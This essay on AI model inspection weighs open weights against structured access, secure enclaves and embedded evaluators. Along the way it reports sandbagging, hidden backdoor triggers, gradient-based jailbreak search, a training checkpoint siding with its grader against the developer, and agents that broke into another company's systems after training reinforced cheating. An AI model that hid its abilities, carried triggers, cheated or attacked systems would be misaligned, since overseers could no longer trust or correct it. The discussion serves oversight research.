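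The best argument for keeping the freedoms together is that companies would otherwise choose the parts that suit them. A company could publish its weights, withhold everything about its training data, restrict who may use the model, and still advertise it as open. Nobel and colleagues call this "openwashing" and accuse Meta of it. A standard that requires everything is harder to game. But this is a reason to be strict about the word "open". A company that doesn't claim to be open can show its model only to inspectors without breaking that standard.

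Nobel and colleagues also think the all-or-nothing view is dangerous for openness. Policymakers who believe they must choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing may ban releases that they could have made safer by holding back one part.

### Reading Windows without publishing it

Microsoft's Government Security Program, which began in January 2003, allowed governments that signed an agreement to read the source code of Windows and look for flaws or hidden back doors. They couldn't publish the code or release their own version of Windows. Russia and NATO were among the first to sign, and China joined within weeks. In 2014 Microsoft also began opening its own secure sites, called Transparency Centers, where officials can examine source code.

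So an owner can let even its rivals' governments look at something valuable without letting them distribute it. But these governments had no right to inspect Windows. Microsoft let them look because they were large customers with suspicions and it wanted their business. It decided whom to admit and on what terms, and an ordinary user who wanted to check whether Windows was spying on her could not join.

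Windows also differs from a closed model because hundreds of millions of people already had copies they could run when governments began reading its source code. Microsoft sold the capability to anyone who would pay but kept the source code secret, mainly to protect its business. A closed AI company withholds the file that runs. It has no readable form to show inspectors instead, so they have to work with the file it wants to keep to itself.

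Giving access only to selected people still risks a leak. In February 2004, parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 appeared on the internet, and clues in the files pointed to Mainsoft, a software company that had licensed the code from Microsoft. Nobody could build a complete copy of Windows from those parts, but a leak of a model's complete weights would have the same effect as publishing them. Inspectors who work on the developer's computers are less likely to leak the weights than inspectors who take copies home.

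### Nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspections separate inspection from distribution even more deliberately, because their purpose is to prevent distribution. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. The other members promise not to acquire them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they comply. The inspectors are concerned with quite small amounts, since the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. They compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find, seal containers and install cameras, but they leave the material in the country's possession.

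The treaty also recognises what it calls an inalienable right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as members keep their promises about weapons. A country may therefore have a claim to reactors and scientific help but not to a bomb, although much of the knowledge is the same.

Such a limit works only while somebody can enforce it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. The agency later obtained wider powers in many countries, because inspectors who see only what their host shows them can miss the most important things. Inspectors of AI companies could have the same problem if a company showed them one model and did not disclose another.

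The comparison between weights and plutonium is flawed in several ways. Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, and an inventory would show if some had been stolen. Someone who steals weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector cannot confirm by counting that the developer still has the only copy. Weights are therefore harder to keep secret, and their secrecy is harder to verify. A nuclear weapon also has hardly any use except to destroy or threaten, whereas people use most AI models for tasks such as translating letters and writing software. For most models, a rule that forbids distribution by default would do a lot of harm and little good.

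### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Disarmament inspectors would face a problem closer to the model inspector's. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads. Each wants to be sure that the other is dismantling real warheads rather than dummies, but neither will let foreign inspectors learn how its weapons work. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

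The inspectors fire neutrons through the object and count how many come out at each of a large number of detectors behind it. Ordinarily these counts would form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner loads each detector with some counts in advance. Suppose a real warhead would let *T* neutrons through to a particular detector. The owner secretly loads that detector with *N* − *T* counts, where *N* is the same agreed number for every detector. If the warhead is real, the final count is

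(*N* − *T*) + *T* = *N*.

*T* varies from place to place, but the total is the same everywhere, so the inspectors see a picture that is blank except for random noise. If the owner has replaced some of the plutonium with another metal, a different number *T*′ gets through, the detector shows *N* − *T* + *T*′, and a blotch appears in the picture.

The owner could still cheat by loading the detectors to match a dummy. So the inspectors also need a warhead they have reason to trust, such as one picked at random from a missile on active duty. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at the last moment which set to use on which object. A set prepared for the dummy would produce a blotch if used on the real warhead. A cheat therefore has at best an even chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 3 per cent over five rounds.

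Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations with an unclassified test object. In 2016 Glaser and Goldston, with Sébastien Philippe and Francesco d'Errico, reported a physical demonstration that compared arrangements of metal cubes. The method shows that an inspector can sometimes learn what she needs without acquiring the object or the information needed to copy it.

But it only answers whether one object matches another, a question both sides have agreed on beforehand. An AI inspector could use a similar test to establish that the model a company runs is the one that evaluators examined. That would be useful, but it would not reveal a fault that both copies share. The inspector would also often want to discover capabilities that nobody has thought to ask about, and a test that answers only a preset question can't find them. The cryptographic proofs in *Accountable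 Algorithms* had the same limitation.

### If inspection has to be open to everyone

In all of these arrangements, somebody decides who may look. Microsoft chose the governments, a country can refuse to admit a particular nuclear inspector, and an astronomer usually has to persuade a committee to grant telescope time. A defender of open weights can reply that this defeats the purpose, because people have a right to inspect without asking permission, and whoever chooses the inspectors can leave out those most likely to find what she wants to hide.

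This reply has a lot of merit. A company has an obvious interest in choosing friendly inspectors and limiting what they see. *Open-Access AI* points out that closed companies decide who gets access and what they can do with it, so everyone else has to take the company's word for a model's safety. Even an honest company can't know who will notice a flaw. It might be a graduate student with an odd idea whom no committee would have approved. New York's laboratory had used FST for years before a judge let a defence expert see the code.

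Researchers who have a public copy of a model don't need the company's permission to inspect it, and the company can't withdraw the copy if it dislikes their findings. Public copies could therefore support a right to inspect in three of the ways Nickel says one right can support another, by making it more secure, protecting it from corruption and providing a backup when it fails. The defender can also compare inspection to a public trial. We wouldn't call a trial public if the court admitted only spectators whom the prosecutor had approved, even if those spectators were honest.

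If everyone has a right to inspect any model without permission, and inspection requires the weights, then everyone is allowed to have the weights. This version of the argument is much better, but it depends mostly on the claim that inspection must be open to everyone, which not everyone who wants outside scrutiny of companies has accepted. A linkage argument is persuasive because it begins with a right that its audience already accepts. Many in this audience would dispute a universal right to inspect, for the same reason that they dispute publishing the weights.

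A law could stop a developer from choosing its own inspectors and still limit who may inspect. It could require the developer to accept experts appointed by a court or regulator, or anyone who meets published conditions, with a right of appeal for people it turns away. A graduate student with an odd idea could then inspect the model if she met the conditions, whatever others thought of the idea.

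These arrangements work less well when people distrust the government too. A government that uses a model to watch its citizens is unlikely to appoint its fiercest critics as inspectors, or to set conditions they can meet. Universities in several countries could hold copies, so that no single government could prevent an inspection. But someone would have to choose the universities, and all of them might refuse a particular critic. No system of selected inspectors can fully replace publication, which would let that critic inspect the model without anyone's permission.

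How much the demand for open inspection should count depends on the model. If a model can do little harm, or people can already do the same things with other models, there is no strong reason to keep any inspector out, and the demand is a good reason to publish the model. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, opening it to every inspector also gives it to anyone who wants to make one. A defender of open inspection would then have to show that including the inspectors a fair selection leaves out is worth that danger. Courts make similar exceptions to the rule that trials are public when they seal some evidence or clear the gallery for a vulnerable witness.

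Even if people had a right to inspect a model without asking permission, that would not entitle them to use it however they liked. A state could let everyone hold the weights and still punish a person who used them to break into a hospital's computers. But it could not take the weights back from everyone else who might try the same thing.

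## Can a model be inspected without giving out its weights?

Someone has to run a model for an evaluator to inspect it, but the developer can do this and send her the outputs and internal values without giving her the weights. What she can learn then depends on how much she may request and who decides that.

### What an evaluator can learn at each depth

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. With black-box access, she can ask it a few hundred questions that an amateur might get stuck on, and have virologists grade the answers. If the answers are good, she has shown that the model has the ability without looking inside it. If they are bad, she has learned much less, because there are several possible explanations. The model might know nothing useful, it might be refusing, a filter might have blocked the answer, or she might have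 asked badly. The model might also be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A developer can help her rule out some of these explanations without revealing any internals. Under black-box access, Charnock and colleagues include a version of the model without trained refusals, the option to switch off filters, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and copies saved earlier in training. With these she can tell whether the model is refusing to answer or is unable to. But she can try only a tiny share of the requests people might make. If somebody tampered with the training data so that the model misbehaves only after reading a certain phrase, she could run a million tests and see nothing wrong unless one of them included the phrase.

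Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose the model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 7,000 tries for an even chance of seeing it once, and about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. But a model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token before picking one. If the developer passes these probabilities on, she can supply the dangerous answer herself and multiply the probabilities of its tokens:

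P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

She gets the figure of 1 in 10,000 from a single run. But this works only for a wording she has thought of, and there may be thousands of other ways to give the same advice.

She can also fine-tune the model to look for the upper limit of what it can do. She sends the developer worked examples in virology, the developer's computers train a copy of the model on them, and she repeats her test. If the scores jump after a little training, a determined misuser could probably get the same improvement. If they don't, she has better evidence of safety than before, but not a true upper limit, because somebody with better examples or more computing power might still raise the scores. Charnock and colleagues classify this kind of fine-tuning as grey-box access, and the freedom to change what the training rewards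 as white-box access.

White-box access also gives her the model's activations, the values its layers compute while it handles a request. She might record them while the model answers truthfully and again while it follows an instruction to lie, then train a simple program to distinguish the two. If the program detects the lying pattern during her virology test, she has reason to suspect sandbagging but not proof, because the program may have picked up some other difference between the two sets of recordings.

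Finally, she can use gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input or the weights would change the output. With gradients she can search for a request that breaks the model's refusals instead of guessing at one. She can also alter the activations partway through an answer and see how the output changes. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on models with public weights in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning had missed. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

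Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an evaluator who sees only outputs can find failures but seldom learn why they happen, so she can't tell where else to expect them. She also can't test the parts of a system separately, and explanations she infers from outputs alone are often misleading. Someone with white-box access can run every black-box test and many others. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data and the developer's own test results.

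This is a strong case against relying on black-box audits, although white-box methods are immature and can't prove that an ability is absent either. It doesn't justify publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues thought developers could provide white-box access through an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers, or at a secure site, with contracts to discourage leaks.

The finished weights are not enough to answer some questions about how the developer trained a model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo worries that a model may start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before the end. It examined copies saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3, after giving them further training on invented documents. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late copy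 sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier copy. Someone who had downloaded only the finished model could not have made this comparison.

| Access | What it adds | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, with filters and refusals switched off if the developer agrees | Showing that a model has an ability | Rare behaviour, hidden triggers, sandbagging |
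| Grey-box | Token probabilities, some internal values, fine-tuning on the evaluator's examples | Measuring rare answers; estimating what a determined user could get out of the model | Answers nobody thought to measure; causes of failures |
| White-box | All activations and gradients; changes to the training objective | Searching for failures; studying their causes | Anything the tools can't yet interpret |
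| Company records | Training data, saved copies, internal test results, staff interviews | Checking how the developer trained and tested the model | Whatever the developer failed to record or chose to withhold |

An evaluator also needs time. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week an evaluator can run her existing tests, but she has little time to design new ones or find out why an old one failed.

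Charnock and colleagues think the companies can clearly provide grey-box access, partly because companies have given outsiders most of its components before. For example, OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government evaluators how their safety filters work. Charnock and colleagues recommend white-box access for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, or when the decision to release depends on the result.

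### Structured access

The governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this kind of arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). Researchers had been debating which models and code to publish, and Shevlane pointed out that a developer could also keep an AI system and let people use it without giving them a copy. This would preserve safe uses while blocking dangerous ones. He preferred cloud systems to software that runs on people's own machines, because users can't easily remove restrictions from a system they don't hold.

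Shevlane was mainly concerned with how people use AI. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied his idea to research, asking what outside researchers would need from such a service for it to replace having the weights. Restrictions that stop a misuser can also stop an evaluator, who may need to remove the model's refusals, ask for dangerous information thousands of times and retrain the model to behave worse. A research service therefore has to give a few people much more freedom than customers have.

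In an early trial of structured access for research, described by Beers and Toner, the French video site Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data of the same form. The researchers wrote their code using the invented data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They never saw the underlying records, so both sides avoided a long legal review.

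Hosting a model doesn't remove every risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used the probabilities a model returned to work out architectural details such as the width of its layers. An outsider with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct more, perhaps including some weights. A developer can limit this by capping the number of requests and recording who made them. Evaluators may also remember what they learned at one company when they work for another, and no interface can prevent that.

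An evaluator also has secrets to protect. If she types her virology questions into a company's interface, the company can read them, and they may end up in the training data of its next model, which would then do well on her test because it had been trained on the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Companies can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator has to take their word for it. She could avoid this by running the model herself, but then the company would have to trust her with the weights.

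### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the computer's owner. The manufacturer of a suitable chip burns secret numbers into the hardware. The chip uses them to produce digital signatures, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a fresh key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so a technician who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

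The chip can also show which software is running. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the software, and signs it. An outsider who has the published software can compute the expected fingerprint herself and compare the two. Suppose a developer and an evaluator want to run her private test on its private model. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, they would do the following:

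1. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off, but gets no other privileges.
2. Each asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each gives the other a mock version of its model or test to write code against.
4. The developer sends in its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in her questions and the code that scores the answers. All of this travels over encrypted connections.
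5. Each reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The code review is awkward because the developer's code may itself contain trade secrets. If the developer blacks out some lines, the evaluator will worry that those lines copy her questions to an outside server. Trask and colleagues solve this by having a separate program check that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list. Models consist of elementary operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers, that are not secret and can't send anything over a network, so the evaluator can approve the hidden lines without reading them.

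She still has to trust the chip's maker to keep its secrets and not to conspire with the company that owns the computer. Researchers have also found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves, for instance by measuring how long operations take.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software in the Dailymotion trial, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret tests. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest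 of the time agreeing on what to run.

Neither side risked exposing a real secret, and Anthropic could see the institute's code. But the trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve a test and then run only what they had approved. The steps done by people were the slow part, even with a test of five rows.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with a proprietary model and secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam in which the student can't see the questions beforehand. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google had released the year before. The questions came from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent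 crime. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no running time, but it puts the computing overhead of an enclave at less than 5 per cent, citing the chipmaker Nvidia, and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The partners published no score. MINT Research says that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model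 is.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of their design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only approved public operations would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody could inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. This last weakness is serious because an enclave protects its users from the company that owns the computer, and here that company also owned the model under test. AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" implies, though much less than if it had typed its questions into Google's ordinary interface.

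The model also fitted on one chip. The largest models need many chips, and the timing of the messages between them could reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues plan to work on larger clusters next, and NIST, the American standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined on similar evaluations.

Both trials used black-box tests. The enclave kept the questions secret but did not show the evaluators the model's internals. An enclave could in principle support white-box inspection too, since the evaluators could have submitted code that reads activations if the developer had approved it. But the two sides must agree beforehand on what to run, as in the warhead test.

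### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works in a developer's office can follow up whatever she finds. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also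 work for its competitors, but that it may share some details when an assessment requires them. METR must keep the six separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier, whose members would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

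Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them, whereas six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. He would still rather have the six than nobody.

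OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which specialises in studying the insides of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks on site. Depending on the task, assessors may see saved copies of models, source code, training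 data and monitoring systems.

This gives outsiders much deeper access than they had a year earlier, and Goodfire's work may be the kind of white-box study that Charnock and colleagues had not yet found at any closed developer. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee from reporting something embarrassing. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects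 to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. It is too early to judge either company's programme by its findings, because OpenAI's assessors haven't reported yet and METR's team has been at Anthropic for only a few weeks.

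### Who controls the inspection?

All of these evaluators had access because a developer granted it. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States that it allowed to assess the model's safety. Other governments had to rely on what the institute and the company told them.

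Developers have some good reasons to be selective about evaluators. An incompetent evaluator would waste their time, and a dishonest one might steal the model. A company also gains less credibility from a good report if the evaluator is lenient. But this discourages companies from picking lenient evaluators only if the public can tell them from strict ones, which is difficult when the evidence is confidential.

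Developers also decide what evaluators may investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, METR investigated how the agents had behaved. MINT Research reports that the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, although OpenAI's account says that training had reinforced complex cheating. METR could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not investigate one of its most important causes. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic later conceded much of this to METR.

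A developer that hosts the tests may be able to watch them. It could learn which dangers worry an evaluator and train the next model to pass her test without making it any safer. It can also end her access, and that threat puts pressure on evaluators even if they take no money from developers. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and AVERI refuses their cash, though MINT Research notes that it accepts free use of their models. But an organisation that exists to evaluate closed models can't do its job if developers stop inviting it, so even honest staff may phrase a criticism more gently than they otherwise would.

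Engineers can do most about the problem of developers watching the tests. An enclave that the developer doesn't control would hide the evaluators' questions and the model's answers from the developer, and once enclaves work across many chips, evaluators could test the largest models this way. Engineers could also help with substitution, where a company submits one model for testing and sells another. The signed fingerprint shows which software ran, but it doesn't by itself show that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. Beers and Toner expect future systems to check this. Developers would still have to agree to use those systems.

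The other defects are mostly political. OpenMined's software lets a model owner refuse any question because someone chose to give owners that power. Better encryption wouldn't change who chooses the evaluator, what she may investigate or when she has to leave. It does weaken the companies' excuses, and Beers and Toner argue that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to turn researchers away. They have a good case for smaller models, but the claim is premature for the largest ones, since nobody has yet run one in an enclave that meets the full design.

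One legal remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who test a model in good faith won't lose their accounts or be sued for it. This would help those who study closed models as ordinary customers, who currently risk both. *Frontier AI Auditing* would limit the protection to researchers who follow established practice, so that a criminal couldn't claim it just by calling himself a researcher. In Hohfeld's terms, a safe harbour gives researchers a liberty to test what they can already reach, but no claim to further access.

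To get more than that, an evaluator needs a law that compels access. The European Commission already has such a power, and Beers and Toner point to an American bill that would make social media companies give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved, so the companies would no longer choose the researchers. A law could also set a minimum period of access, stop companies from vetoing publication and let evaluators appeal if they were cut off. None of this requires a company to release its weights.

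Inspection would have limits even if it were compulsory. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible, partly for technical reasons.

MINT Research reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring the largest developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries. Since the developers commission the audits, they may still be able to pick the auditors. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule that would let companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor.

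## Do public weights let people see what a model will do?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can inspect the model. The companies behind Nvidia's open letter think this makes AI safer, because researchers everywhere can look for flaws and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that publication lets civil society, regulators and other companies compare a developer's claims with what the model does.

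Programmers call this idea Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If enough people look, any flaw will be obvious to somebody. But this helps with AI models only if those people can recognize a flaw when they see it.

### Why many eyes help with software

A programmer who reads a messaging program's code can find the line that copies messages to an outside server, because she understands the instructions. The program on her phone might still contain something else. If the build is reproducible, she can check by compiling the published code under controlled conditions and comparing the result with her copy bit by bit. If they match, whatever reviewers have learned about the code is also true of the program on her phone.

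Once somebody finds a flaw, fixing it usually takes a few lines of code. The developer releases the fix as an update, and users have good reason to install it because the flaw endangers them.

Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, though. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting about the security of government software, records a participant's complaint that nobody really reviews open-source code. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of flaws, and mention flaws that remained in public code for years. The record of open-source software is more mixed than the letter suggests. But a competent reviewer who looks at the code can usually understand what she finds and act on it.

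### What reviewers can't check in a model

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that people reviewing a language model mostly lack these advantages, even if the developer publishes the weights, data and training code. Reviewers have to test the model instead of reading it, and good results on one set of requests don't guarantee good results on another. Harmless training data doesn't guarantee harmless answers either, because a model can write things that were not in its data.

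It is also hard to confirm where the weights came from. A reviewer would have to train the model again, which few organisations can afford, and she would almost certainly get slightly different weights. One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00, then does the same after adding the second 0.004, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds up to 1.01. Chips split long sums into parts and add the parts in different orders, so their results differ slightly, and these differences carry into the next step of training. A mismatch between the reviewer's weights and the published ones therefore doesn't show that the developer lied.

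A dishonest developer could publish an innocent data set but train the model on a few extra documents. A few can be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular phrase sets off. The developer could also leave the tampered documents in the published data, which is too vast for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Researchers have shown that in theory someone can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even with access to the weights. If a reviewer did find one, she might not be able to prove who was responsible, because the developer could have collected the documents from a website where somebody else had planted them.

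Flaws in a model are also hard to repair. Developers can fine-tune the model to remove a flaw, but this is unreliable and sometimes only makes the flaw harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but very expensive. People who run ordinary software usually want the update because the flaw endangers them, but someone who uses a flawed model to get instructions for a weapon wants to keep the flaw, and he can go on using his old copy.

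Zingg and colleagues compare how much a user has to trust the developer in each case:

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has to take on trust | How the developer trained the model, which model answers her, and what changes later | That the published data and code produced these weights, and that the data hides no backdoor | In principle little; in practice, the build tools, other software the program relies on, and the quality of other people's reviews |
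| What she can check | The answers to her own requests, including benchmark questions | Also the internal values, the training code, the data, and parts of the training, approximately | The code, and whether the program came from it |
| What a dishonest developer has to do | Keep the answers looking normal and pass any required tests | Also hide the tampering in the published weights, data or code | Make malicious code look harmless to people who can read it |

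A fully open model is easier to check than a closed one, though it falls well short of open-source software. A user who runs her own copy knows that the developer hasn't quietly replaced it with a cheaper model. If the training data is public, she can search it for benchmark questions to find out whether the model was trained on them. The training code is ordinary software, so Linus's law applies to it as much as to any other program. Zingg and colleagues mainly worry that people will expect more than this and trust a model just because it is open.

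They also think that publishing weights currently helps attackers more than defenders. Someone with the weights can search more efficiently for requests that get past a model's refusals, and those requests sometimes work on other models, including closed ones. But researchers learned much of what they know about these attacks from open-weight models and applied it to closed ones, so publishing weights can also help developers build safer models later.

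### Could better tools change the verdict?

Zingg and colleagues say their analysis depends on today's tools and could change as these improve. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe one such improvement in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights at the company Gensyn so that anyone can repeat any step of the training exactly. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the way the computers generated random numbers, and published a digital fingerprint of each step.

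An auditor can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare her result with the published one. Repeating the whole run would take one auditor too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each check a few steps. If the developer had added undisclosed documents, the results for the steps that used them wouldn't match.

Training was about five times slower with this method than with an optimised version of the standard software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks. Kimi K3 has over 1,700 times as many weights as OPEN-1B, so the method is a long way from working on a leading model. The method also wouldn't expose a backdoor that the developer had left in the published data, because every step would match.

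Zingg and colleagues discuss another possibility, in which the developer trains the model inside a secure enclave. The chip signs a report that connects the training code, the data and the finished weights, so users have to trust the chip's maker instead of the developer. So far researchers have shown this to work only for small models and for fine-tuning. The public could fully check the report only if it had the code, data and weights. An auditor with private access to all three could presumably do the same for a closed model, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

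### What scientists can do with public weights

A scientist can learn a lot from a model without proving that it has no hidden faults, but she needs to know which model she studied, and other people need to be able to study the same one. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models usually don't meet these requirements.

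Companies change their models, which can make tests hard to repeat. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. The two versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A chatbot also contains more than a language model. If it does a sum correctly, a scientist may not know whether the model worked it out or the company had connected it to a calculator. Hidden instructions and filters cause the same confusion.

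Scientists also need information that closed models don't provide. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands what could replace a pillow on a camping trip. She gives it a story about a girl who stuffs an old sweater, and needs to compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the next word. The most likely next word may be neither of these, so she can't make the comparison from the model's answer alone. Asking the model for the probabilities doesn't help, because it can't look them up.

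Michaelov and colleagues think a closed model is enough to show that some AI system can do a task, or to produce something others can check, such as a mathematical proof. Research on how ChatGPT affects its users has to study ChatGPT itself. For measuring and comparing models, they recommend open weights. Open weights are only sometimes enough to explain how a model works, because studying the effects of training may require the training data, the code or copies of the model saved during training.

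This is an argument about research methods rather than an experiment, and its conclusions depend partly on what companies choose to offer. A company could keep old versions available, let scientists use the model without the extra components, and reveal the probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that let users choose an exact version and guaranteed it would stay available. If one did, scientists could do much more with closed models, though they would have to trust the company to keep its promise.

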